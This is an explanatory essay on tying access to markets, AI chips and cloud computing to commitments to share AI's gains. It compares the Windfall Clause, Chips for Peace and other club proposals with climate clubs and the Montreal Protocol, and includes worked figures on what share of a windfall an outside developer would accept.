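# Tying access to markets, chips and cloud computing to AI sharing commitments

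## What does it mean to tie access to sharing AI's gains?

Advanced AI could bring its developers very large profits, and by default most of that money would go to people in the few countries where those developers work. Several firms and governments have promised or proposed to share part of the gains with others. But the developer that ends up with the gains may not have made such a promise.

An access condition is a rule that lets a developer or state sell into certain markets, buy AI chips or rent computing power only if it accepts an obligation to share its gains from AI, or pays a charge instead. The states or firms behind the rule would form a club whose members accept the obligation themselves and give one another benefits that they withhold from outsiders, meaning developers and states that have not accepted it.

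### What a sharing duty covers

The sharing duty can take three forms, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) matches to stages of production. A developer can share resources: compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), data, skilled people and know-how about training. It can share access to finished systems through apps or a programming interface, or by publishing a model for anyone to download. Or it can share financial proceeds as cash, as company stock, or through taxes that a government then spends abroad.

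Recipients would not value these equally. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, so free access to a model does little for them. Cost is also a barrier for people who are online. At early-2025 prices, Dennis and colleagues estimated that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling fast. Compute is worth little to a country without engineers to use it. Money avoids most of these problems because recipients can spend it on AI or anything else, though somebody still has to decide who gets it.

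Handing over chips or training methods can create a competitor for the giver. It can also worsen a race between developers by giving a laggard a reason to enter. An outsider would presumably resist a duty to share these things more than a duty to pay money. A duty to pay is also easier to enforce at a border or in a licence, because an official can check a payment more easily than judge whether a firm's free access was generous enough.

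### The Windfall Clause

The best-known duty to share money comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). It proposes that AI firms sign a binding contract to donate part of any enormous profits they later make. They would sign well before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. The paper defines a windfall as annual pre-tax profits of roughly 1% of world economic output or more.

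Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, using the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 forecast, puts world output for 2026 at $123.6 trillion, so a firm with profits equal to 2% of world output would earn about $2.47 trillion a year.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the slice | Owed |
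|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | $124 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,112 billion | $11 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,236 billion | $247 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |
| Total | | $2,472 billion | $258 billion |

The sum is (0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 1) = 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of the firm's profits.

Some features of this design would suit a club that wanted to impose it on others. The threshold rises with the world economy, so economic growth alone doesn't make ordinary profits count as windfalls. Total payments rise smoothly, so a firm has no reason to hold its earnings just below a threshold. Small payments start early, which gives everyone practice and gives a court some evidence that the firm was serious about the contract.

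In 2020 only one firm, the state oil company Saudi Aramco, earned enough to reach even the 1% rate. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of world output. Nvidia is now on course to reach the 1% rate too. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts the chip designer's net income at $65.3 billion for the quarter ended 25 October. Four such quarters would make $261 billion, or 0.2% of world output, on which it would owe about $1.4 billion under the schedule. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because net income is measured after tax. Nvidia would still need nearly five times that profit to reach the 20% bracket. The firm now closest to a windfall is also the one whose chips a club would most want to withhold from others, which makes an access condition a little awkward.

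The schedule does not specify who receives the money. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether each state should get the same amount, whether the split should follow population, and whether poorer countries should come first. A club could hardly demand payment from outsiders before answering these questions.

### The firms that never sign

The Clause is a contract, so it can't bind a firm that never signs it. Good drafting can only stop signatories from avoiding their duty to share profits. If a signatory moves its profits to a subsidiary, the contract can cover subsidiaries. If it sells its AI to a company that isn't bound, the sale price counts as profit, so the duty applies to that money.

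A voluntary scheme also tends to attract the firms least likely to owe anything. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing is cheap, using the example of a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, the commitment costs $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. For a firm with a 50% chance, the same calculation gives $32 billion, and an earlier windfall would raise the cost further. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that willingness to sign should fall as a firm's prospect of a near-term windfall rises.

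A bound firm may also have to compete for capital with an unbound one, which can offer investors higher returns. In the 2% example, the difference is $258 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, and a particularly bad one because it would give the less public-spirited competitor an advantage. They tentatively suggest paying the duty in stock while letting the firm raise money through new preferred shares, whose claim on windfall profits would rank ahead of that of the donated shares.

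This seems unlikely to work. If the duty takes the same fraction of future profits, new investors will pay less for their shares however the firm pays it, and a firm that donates stock can always use cash to buy back the same amount. If new investors are exempt, the duty covers a smaller share of profits as the firm sells new stock. If a start-up signs with 100 shares outstanding and later sells 900 exempt ones, the duty applies to only a tenth of its profits.

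The one real case fits what the objection predicts, though a single case is limited evidence. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started as a non-profit and later restructured to raise capital. It capped investors' returns, and any money above the cap was to go to a non-profit. At the start of 2025, Dennis and colleagues knew of no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold. They cited press reports that OpenAI planned to drop the cap to attract investors.

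The newer pledges are looser. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes several. Anthropic has said it will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders approve. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund with a stake in AI companies generally, and Elon Musk has pledged some SpaceX shares. The companies have not decided who will benefit or who will make that choice. A club could not ask an outsider to match commitments this vague, and the pledges do not bind competitors.

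An access condition would change investors' calculations. A firm that has not committed to sharing its gains loses most of its advantage if it must pay the equivalent of the sharing duty to reach customers, or cannot get the chips to build its product without signing. The condition works only while access is worth more to the firm than the money it would have to share.

### Levers, and forms of condition

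A club could withhold three things, the first of which is access to its customers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers places that host no frontier developer and so cannot regulate a model during development. Their markets still give them some influence over how developers deploy models there and what those developers must demonstrate. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* is more cautious and suggests that a country may be able to use this kind of leverage only once before suppliers reduce their dependence on that country.

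Chip supply is a second lever because advanced chipmaking has several chokepoints, stages where a few suppliers have enough control to deny others access. Dennis and colleagues name ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the circuits, and Nvidia, which designs chips. Governments already restrict chip supply for other purposes by requiring export licences, which are permissions to ship controlled items abroad. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, the United States imposed a licence requirement in 2025 on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision. US rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build abroad with American technology.

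The last lever is rented computing power. Many developers use processors in someone else's data centre, and the owner can increase, reduce or cut off their access, which is much harder to do with a chip already delivered.

How much the club could withhold depends on who joins. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the compute behind frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries. A club with neither country would have little compute to withhold, but it could still restrict access to its customers and, if the Netherlands joined, to ASML's chipmaking machines.

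Whichever lever it used, the club would have to choose what happens to an outsider that does not sign:

- Refusal: no sale, no chips or no rented compute.
- A charge: the outsider gets access but pays roughly what a bound competitor would owe, less anything it has already paid under a similar duty at home.
- A licence term: the outsider gets access under a permit, and the duty is one of the permit's conditions.

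Refusing access is simple to announce, but it can shut out more people than intended. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody until the government lifted the controls. Refusal also deprives the club's own members of the product and raises no money, whereas a charge raises money even from an outsider that never agrees to anything.

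Licence terms would build on the most familiar system, export control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes export control as already making access conditional, and cites an American rule, withdrawn in May 2025, that would have tied market access to verifiable compliance. The example supports only the mechanism of conditional access, because the compliance it required was unrelated to sharing gains.

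### Two bargains that look alike

Most writing on conditional access to AI concerns a different deal, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

In the better-known bargain, a state obeys safety or security rules and receives AI benefits in return. Dennis and colleagues suggest that frontier states could offer benefits to countries that join international safety agreements. They model this "grand bargain" on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, Chips for Peace, also draws on that programme. Governments are now discussing something close to this bargain. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes a compromise at the group's June 2026 summit in Evian, under which "trusted partners" would get access to advanced American models if they accepted conditions on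 use and oversight that suit Washington. *Sovereign by necessity?* lists what a supplier might ask for: limits on technology cooperation with China, security commitments, or purchasing decisions that follow the supplier's lead.

Here, an outsider gets access in return for a promise to share. Suppose a developer outside the club builds the best model in the world and wants to sell it to the club's hospitals and banks. The club agrees, provided that the developer signs something like the Windfall Clause. Sharing, which was the reward in the earlier bargain, is now a condition of the deal, and most of the beneficiaries took no part in the negotiation.

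A country with no AI industry gives up little when it accepts safety rules in exchange for cheap access to models, so its agreement is unsurprising. That agreement is almost no evidence about whether a leading developer would hand over a tenth of its profits, even though a club might well want both deals and could put them in the same treaty.

### Rules in force

No AI rule in force appears to make access to markets, chips or cloud computing conditional on sharing AI's gains, though an individual chip licence or an unpublished agreement between governments could contain such a term. The conditions that governments openly discuss concern security, oversight and loyalty to the supplier's foreign policy. Sharing is still only a recommendation. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper addressed to the G7, recommended in February that G7 members ensure that the Global South benefits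 from AI.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seems to come closest to making sharing compulsory. *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026) covered the plan in June, when Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for the public to own half of the AI companies. The bill would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held 50% of its equity. Congress could then draw 5% of the resulting fund's average market value each year, less running costs.

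This duty is far heavier than the Windfall Clause's and takes effect at a tiny fraction of the profits. It would also bind companies that had made no pledge, which the Clause cannot do. But it would work through taxation, without conditions on access to markets, chips or compute, and the money would go to people in the United States.

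## Who has proposed a club that ties chips or markets to obligations?

Researchers have proposed clubs that, unlike the Senate bill, would put pressure on outsiders by denying them chips or customers, but nearly all of these clubs are meant to make AI safer. Of the four designs below, only Chips for Peace also requires members to share, and its penalties suit the safety duty much better than the sharing duty.

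### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a club whose members make three commitments. Most other states could join if they accepted all three. O'Keefe was also the lead author on the Windfall Clause, published four years earlier.

The first commitment is for each member to regulate the safety of frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models) developed or deployed in its territory. The rules would follow common standards and cover only catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Regulators would monitor the largest users of cloud computing, which should reveal who might be training such a model while leaving most developers alone.

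The member states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would also have to contribute to programmes that spread the benefits, especially to members in the Global South. Recipients might choose cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, support for building their own expertise, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead in deciding what the richer members should promise.

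Finally, members would work together to keep high-risk AI systems from non-members. They would protect models against theft and coordinate export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. They could later extend the controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to dangerous models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

These commitments are meant to support one another. Sharing compensates states for the costs of safety rules and export controls. Export controls protect the other two commitments, because a developer could otherwise move to a country with no safety rules or duty to share. The club could make the controls effective because, when O'Keefe wrote, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of advanced AI chips.

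O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly, and instead proposes an intergovernmental organisation that would publish standards for each member to write into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect or evaluate members, and members would assess one another. Powerful members would also use their own intelligence services, police and diplomats to find and correct failures to comply. A state that still did not comply would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier AI hardware and software.

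Chips for Peace ties chips to sharing, at least for members. A rich member that refused to contribute could in principle lose its supply. But O'Keefe presents the inspections as a way to harmonise domestic regulation, and gives no contribution rate and no test for when a member has shared too little. The United States would owe the most and be the hardest member to expel. The leading developers, the largest cloud companies and the main designer of AI chips were all American, so the remaining members would lose most of what the club had to offer.

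### O'Keefe's own doubts

O'Keefe says we are far from understanding what an attractive and just sharing scheme would look like. Many people in the Global South feel nuclear sharing programmes fell short of their promises. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* describes the history of international benefit sharing as mixed, with little effect on imbalances of power. China may also offer technology with fewer conditions. To attract members, a club would have to make ambitious promises to share AI.

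But if the club shares more, a member can also take more with it when it leaves. O'Keefe worries that a state could join, receive chips and model weights, and then defect while keeping them. It would have the means to build dangerous systems and no obligation to build them safely.

How serious this is depends on what the club shares. Sharing money mostly avoids the problem, because the club can stop paying. It can also switch off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot easily recover chips from another country's data centre. A draft agreement by MIRI, a research institute, to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would require any state that withdraws to help neutralise its chip clusters over 12 months. This relies on the cooperation of a government that has decided to leave, although MIRI would back the requirement with sanctions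 and, in extreme cases, sabotage.

O'Keefe also has doubts about the states that would enforce the rules. Chips for Peace probably works best if private firms do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may regulate their national champions too lightly, or build frontier systems themselves. Nobody knows whether inspectors could verify compliance at an acceptable cost, and arms control bodies have often struggled for funding. If China made its own advanced chips, the club would be much weaker unless it admitted China.

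### Three designs built for safety

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases its proposal on nuclear controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids its parties to export nuclear material to states that do not comply with the agency's safeguards. Belfield proposes an AI agency to carry out inspections and a Secure Chips Agreement, whose parties would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state could regain access by coming into compliance.

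This threat should stay effective for some time because new chips make old ones obsolete within a few years, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile. The agreement would also need few founding members, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. By comparison, each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and might seem to divide states unfairly into those that may have a technology and those that may not. Gulf states that import many chips but have little AI regulation could resent it.

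Sharing is one of the agency's three tasks, alongside setting safeguards and monitoring compliance. The agency would help countries develop skills and computing infrastructure. Belfield also mentions a French commission's recommendation of a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism, which would pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. But a state could still buy chips without contributing to any of this, provided its safety regime passed inspection.

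*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme that relies mainly on access to customers. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, checking whether a state had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them on its firms. Participating states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The ban would cover a car designed with an uncertified country's model as well as the model itself. Members could also refuse to export chips to those jurisdictions. The scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for military or intelligence use.

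Punishing a rule-breaker usually harms the punisher too, so each state hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the import and export bans a condition of certification. A state that declined to enforce them would lose its own certificate, so states would enforce the bans by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so. Such a strict agreement is harder to launch, however, and could collapse if a few large markets left. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think that a few major players could start it and let the trade bans draw in others.

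The fourth and most forceful design is a proposed agreement among middle powers, states with real economic weight but little chance of winning an AI race, to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. If a state pursued dangerous research outside an agreed verification system, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence.

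The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. That is about $25 trillion, on the output forecast used for the Windfall Clause example, and 1.7 billion people. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan together have fewer than 800 million people, so a club of rich democracies could not meet the population threshold without India or several other populous countries.

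A superpower that expected superintelligence within a few years might accept severe sanctions for the chance of a decisive lead. It could also offer individual members a good deal to leave the agreement. The agreement could punish members heavily for leaving, but it would probably hold only if their leaders believed that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival, because members with weaker motives would be easier to persuade to leave.

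| Design | Who is bound | Lever | Main obligation | Penalty | Must anyone share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Member states | Chips, chipmaking equipment, possibly cloud computing and model weights | Safety rules, sharing and nonproliferation | Expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software | Yes, the members that gain most |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip exporters, and states that want to import | Advanced chips | Compliance with the agency's safeguards | No large chip purchases until the state complies | No, though the agency promotes sharing |
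| Jurisdictional certification | States, for civilian AI only | Access to customers, optionally chips | Minimum safety standards, possibly including a duty to enforce the bans | Import bans, optionally export bans | No, though an international body should promote sharing |
| Middle-power agreement | Members, with penalties aimed at any state | AI hardware and software, and access to customers | No development of superintelligence | Sanctions rising to economic isolation, with force in extreme cases | No, sharing is not among the main terms |

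### Could sharing take the place of safety?

These proposals would need little change to cover sharing commitments. Belfield's agency could check whether a state has a law that makes its AI developers pay part of any windfall abroad, and whether it collects the money. Trager and colleagues' certificate could cover the same two points. Inspectors might find this easier than judging whether a model is dangerous, since they would be checking tax receipts.

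A club that demands a share of profits would have much less reason to carry out its threat than a club that demands safety. Suppose a state with a promising AI developer refuses to join a safety club. The club withholds chips, and the developer trains a weaker model or none. The members are safer than before, even though the state never gave in. Now suppose the club only wanted the developer to share its profits. If it withholds chips, the developer earns less, the chip supplier loses a customer and the members still receive no money. The state could reasonably guess that the club would back down.

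A sharing club has more reason than a safety club to charge outsiders rather than ban them, because it would collect the money even if they never signed.

One motive behind the safety designs does apply to sharing commitments. States that regulate their own developers don't want unregulated competitors to undercut them. Belfield expects these states to refuse chips to a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. MIRI recommends banning AI services from non-members, partly because foreign firms could save money by neglecting safety. Firms that had to share their profits would have a similar reason to lobby for enforcement against firms that did not.

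But this lobby would push hard for enforcement only once profits were enormous. Under the Windfall Clause schedule, Nvidia would currently owe about 0.5% of its profits, which hardly seems worth a trade dispute. Shareholders of a firm well into the 20% bracket would care a great deal whether competitors paid too.

The better-known bargain, in which sharing is the reward, has precedents outside AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that security agreements often offer benefits to persuade states to join or stay. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to AI only "more speculatively" and list how to get states to participate as an open question.

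Proposals that include a duty to share tend to make it weak. In the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states would agree to report evidence of dangerous AI development, including suspected violations. But they would agree only to "collaborate in good-faith" towards measures that distribute the benefits globally, so a government could do almost nothing to share them and plausibly claim to have complied.

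### Who would gain enough to enforce it?

If export controls prevent a global catastrophe, the Netherlands gets the full benefit for its own population, no matter how many other countries are also protected. By contrast, a dollar that goes to one country is unavailable to another.

The countries that would gain most from sharing are mostly not the ones that control the supply of chips. The $258 billion a year from the Windfall Clause example would be about $31 for each of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. If the split followed population, the Netherlands would receive about $560 million a year, a modest reward for a state that would be risking ASML's exports. A scheme that favoured poorer countries would give it less or nothing. India would receive about $45 billion under the population split, but it makes no chipmaking machines that a club could withhold.

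They do have customers, so a sharing club might do better with market access than with chips. India's population makes it an obvious founding member, but many Indians cannot afford much AI, so a developer would lose less by leaving India than the number of potential users suggests.

States that do control chip supply can also find more attractive uses for it. Forethought, a research organisation, advises chip-supplying middle powers to use their position to secure frontier AI for their own companies and armed forces. A government can extract only so many concessions, and it would probably seek that one before payments to a global fund. Sam Manning of the research centre GovAI said on the Lawfare podcast that schemes to share resources or models conflict with many other incentives.

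Powerful states may still support sharing for their own reasons. Dennis and colleagues note that the US government might use it to further its economic and security interests, and O'Keefe suggests that an American offer could compete with China's development programmes. This explains why the United States might share its own gains, but not why it would force other countries to share theirs. If its purpose is to win influence, it would presumably prefer that China not share.

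A club could make enforcement more rewarding by paying only the states that enforce. Safety clubs cannot do this, because a state that contributes nothing still benefits when others prevent a catastrophe. If the same $258 billion were split only among members that together have 20% of the world's population, they would receive about $155 per person. The Netherlands would then receive about $2.8 billion a year, five times what it would get from a worldwide split.

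This would leave out most of the world's poor until their governments joined. A country with no AI industry could join easily, as it might only have to adopt the club's import rules. But each new recipient would reduce the payments to everyone else, so existing members would have a reason to delay admitting countries with small markets. Members of a safety club have a reason to admit more countries, since each one that joins leaves reckless developers with one less place to go.

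Adding a sharing duty to a club that already has a safety reason to exist, as O'Keefe does, seems more promising. The members would maintain the chip controls for their own protection, and the same inspectors and penalties could enforce the sharing duty. But the extra duty could drive away the states whose participation matters most for safety. A government that would accept inspections might refuse to join if the same treaty also cost its largest company $258 billion a year. If the other members feared a catastrophe enough, they would probably drop the sharing duty to get that government's signature.

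## When would an outsider accept, and would it pay after winning?

Whether an outsider accepts a duty to share depends on what it would lose by refusing. Economists have studied this kind of choice closely for climate agreements, where a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and receives only a small part of the benefit. Their models help explain when a penalty is large enough to persuade non-members to join. AI adds a difficulty, because the outsider would accept the duty before it had any windfall and would have to pay after it had won.

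### Free riding and the climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) begins with the problem of free riding. Every country benefits when others cut emissions, so each would rather let the others pay. International law doesn't solve this, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it.

In the simplest version of the model, the efficient carbon price equals the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. A country acting alone counts only the damage it suffers itself, which is proportional to its share of the world economy, so a country with a tenth of world output sets a tenth of the efficient price. Given the actual sizes of national economies, the average price is about 12% of the efficient one.

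Voluntary coalitions improve on this only slightly. Two countries do better by agreeing on a higher price, but the agreed price rises with every new member, and so does the amount a member could save by leaving. If all countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable.

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. In one example, the other rich countries have joined at a price of $25 a ton and the United States is deciding whether to join. The amounts are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

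| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| **Total without a tariff** | **−1.2** | **+7.0** |
| Effect of a 4% tariff | +36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total with the tariff** | **+35.5** | **−8.6** |

Without the tariff, joining costs the country $8.2 billion a year. With it, joining is worth $44.1 billion.

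Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States gains by imposing the tariff on the remaining non-members. A large group of buyers can push down the price of its imports by taxing them, so members profit from carrying out the threat. A club that withholds chips does not profit in this way, because its suppliers lose a customer. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and wants governments to amend trade law to forbid retaliation.

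### How much a penalty can achieve

Nordhaus ran the model with 44 combinations of target carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At a target price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% got every region to join. At $50, a 5% tariff captured more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, the club largely failed, and with medium tariffs the average carbon price was lower than with the $50 target.

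The tariff penalty fails at high prices because it stays the same while the cost of joining rises. A country that would set a price of $2.50 on its own has to raise it to $25 to join, and one that would set $10 has to raise it to $100. A duty to share a percentage of a windfall has the same problem, because the amount owed grows with the windfall while the value of ordinary trade with the club may not.

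In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) use a more detailed model of world trade in which non-members can retaliate. They look for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

| Founding members | Highest carbon price per ton | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
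| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |
| Efficient price everywhere, for comparison | $156 | 41.0% |

The club achieves between 33% and 68% of the ideal cut, depending on who starts it. When the European Union and the United States start it, countries with close trade ties to them, such as Canada and Turkey, join first. Each new member raises the cost of staying out, and Australia and India join last.

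This is encouraging for clubs in general, but less so for an AI club that starts without the United States and China. In the climate model, those two countries add the most to the penalty as founders, and they also have the leading AI developers.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also modelled a milder policy, in which countries tax the carbon in their imports without using the tax to make others join. It achieved only 3.4% of the possible reduction in emissions. Much of the world's carbon comes from making things that are never exported, and a foreign firm can't lower its tax by cutting its own emissions if the rate depends on its industry's national average. A charge on an outsider's AI sales to members could similarly raise some money without affecting its other profits.

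Nordhaus's model rules out payments between members because they make coalitions unstable, which is a problem for a club built around sharing. Suppose three regions gain 300 from cooperating, a majority can set the terms, and they first agree to take 100 each. Two of them can do better by voting for 110 each and leaving the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two more than 110, and a new majority can overturn any division in the same way. A climate club can avoid this problem by negotiating over a single carbon price, but a sharing club exists to divide money, so it would probably need to fix a formula, such as equal payments per person, before it admitted anyone.

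### The Montreal Protocol

These are models, and no government has tried Nordhaus's club. The closest real test is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. As of 1 January 1990, UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from countries outside the treaty (non-parties). A ban on exports to non-parties took full effect in 1993, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Members also banned imports of listed products containing the chemicals from non-parties, including refrigerators and car air-conditioners.

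The treaty also raised the possibility of banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Such a ban would have covered many electronics, but members dropped the idea in 1993 because traces of the chemicals were expensive or impossible to detect.

The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* reports that the Montreal Protocol had 46 ratifications at first and universal membership by 2009. The economist Scott Barrett, interviewed by Gorecki (2019), gives much of the credit to the trade rules, because once many countries had joined, those outside could neither buy CFCs from members nor sell to them, and so preferred to do what the members were doing. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* describes the same effect of growing membership in the Kigali Amendment, a later addition to the treaty covering a group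 of greenhouse gases.

South Korea is the best evidence for this view. The OECD reports that the country's production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and that it could probably have become self-sufficient. South Korea also expected the switch to cost far more than it would receive in aid. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European customers. It joined in 1992, and the threat seems to have worked even though members never banned most of those electronics.

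India and China are harder to explain this way. Both said they would join only with enough financial help, and very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before members agreed in 1990 to create a fund. The fund started with $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Countries had other reasons to join, including a ten-year grace period and signals from large manufacturers that they were abandoning the chemicals. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of these factors, though it thinks the fund brought in the two largest holdouts and the trade rules then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else.

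That reading seems fair, and it limits what an AI club can learn from the case. Replacing CFCs was cheap, and some firms saved money by doing it, so the trade penalty only had to outweigh a small cost. The two most important holdouts were also paid to join. A sharing club would instead be asking its most important holdout, the developer most likely to win, to pay.

### The largest share an outsider would accept

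The same comparison of joining and staying out gives a simple condition for AI. Suppose a developer outside the club can get chips and customers from members if it accepts the sharing duty. Write:

- s for the share of the windfall it would owe
- V for the total windfall if it wins the race to the most profitable AI
- M for its ordinary trading profit from access, which it earns whether or not it wins
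- p_in for its chance of winning with access, and p_out for its chance without.

If the developer cares only about expected profit, it accepts when

(1 − s) · p_in · V + M ≥ p_out · V

The left side is what it expects to keep if it joins, and the right side is what it expects if it refuses. Rearranging gives the largest share it would accept:

s = 1 − p_out/p_in + M/(p_in · V)

These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody can measure these chances. Let V be $10 trillion, M be $50 billion and p_in be 0.20. If refusing would cut the developer's chance of winning to 0.05, the limit is 1 − 0.25 + 0.025, or 77.5%. If refusing would cut it only to 0.18, the limit is 1 − 0.90 + 0.025, or 12.5%.

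Almost all of the difference comes from the ratio of the two chances. Trading profit adds only 2.5 percentage points in either case, and it adds less as the windfall grows:

| Total windfall | Limit if p_out = 0.05 | Limit if p_out = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 100% | 35% |
| $10 trillion | 77.5% | 12.5% |
| $100 trillion | 75.3% | 10.3% |

Lost sales are a fixed penalty, so a large enough windfall makes them trivial, which is Nordhaus's $100 problem again. Losing chips lowers the chance of getting the windfall at all, so that penalty grows with the size of the windfall. For comparison, the Windfall Clause would take about 10% of a firm's profits if they equaled 2% of world output, and more than 12.5% once they passed roughly 2.5%. A developer that could do nearly as well outside the club might accept the Clause for a moderate windfall and refuse it for a huge one.

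Market access could matter more than the table suggests if a club put a tariff on all of the home country's exports, as Nordhaus's does. In the American example, the trade effects of joining came to $52.3 billion a year. Ten years of that would add 26 percentage points to the limit on a $10 trillion windfall, raising the lower figure from 12.5% to about 39%. But the tariff would fall on the whole country, so it would work only if the government made its developer accept the duty to share.

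The windfall may also depend on selling to members, whereas the condition assumes that V is the same whether or not the winner can sell to them. If a winner shut out of members' markets could earn only 60% as much, the 12.5% limit would rise to 48.5%. This assumes that members would refuse to buy the best AI in the world, which may be hard once it exists.

A club would also have trouble finding out the limit, because the developer knows more about its own progress and has a strong incentive to claim that it can do without the club's chips. If its true chance of winning without them is 0.05 but it convinces the club that the chance is 0.18, it will have to share only 12.5% when it would have accepted 77.5%. Substitute chips from a rival bloc would actually raise the chance to 0.18.

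### Access helps the outsider win

A club can demand the most when its chips do the most to help the outsider win. In the 77.5% case, the club quadruples the developer's chance of winning.

The most the developer would pay, averaged over winning and losing, is (p_in − p_out) · V + M, or $1.55 trillion in the 77.5% case and $250 billion in the 12.5% case. If its extra chance of winning comes entirely from lower chances for developers inside the club, their expected windfall falls by $1.5 trillion in the first case and $200 billion in the second. In both cases, the payment exceeds their loss by at most $50 billion, which is the developer's trading profit.

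So the deal mostly moves money from the shareholders of members' own developers to the people who receive the shared funds. A government that wants its national champion to win would see little point in it. The deal makes more sense for members without a leading developer, or if the outsider's chances of winning would come mainly at the expense of another developer that shares nothing.

### A reason for rivals to join together

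*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds that firms may also benefit from accepting the duty, which the condition above treats purely as a cost. In the paper's model, firms race to develop transformative AI, and each can go faster by spending less on safety. If the winner has been careless, a disaster may destroy the prize for everyone. A Windfall Clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms have less reason to neglect safety. The Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up profits while a rival refuses to sign.

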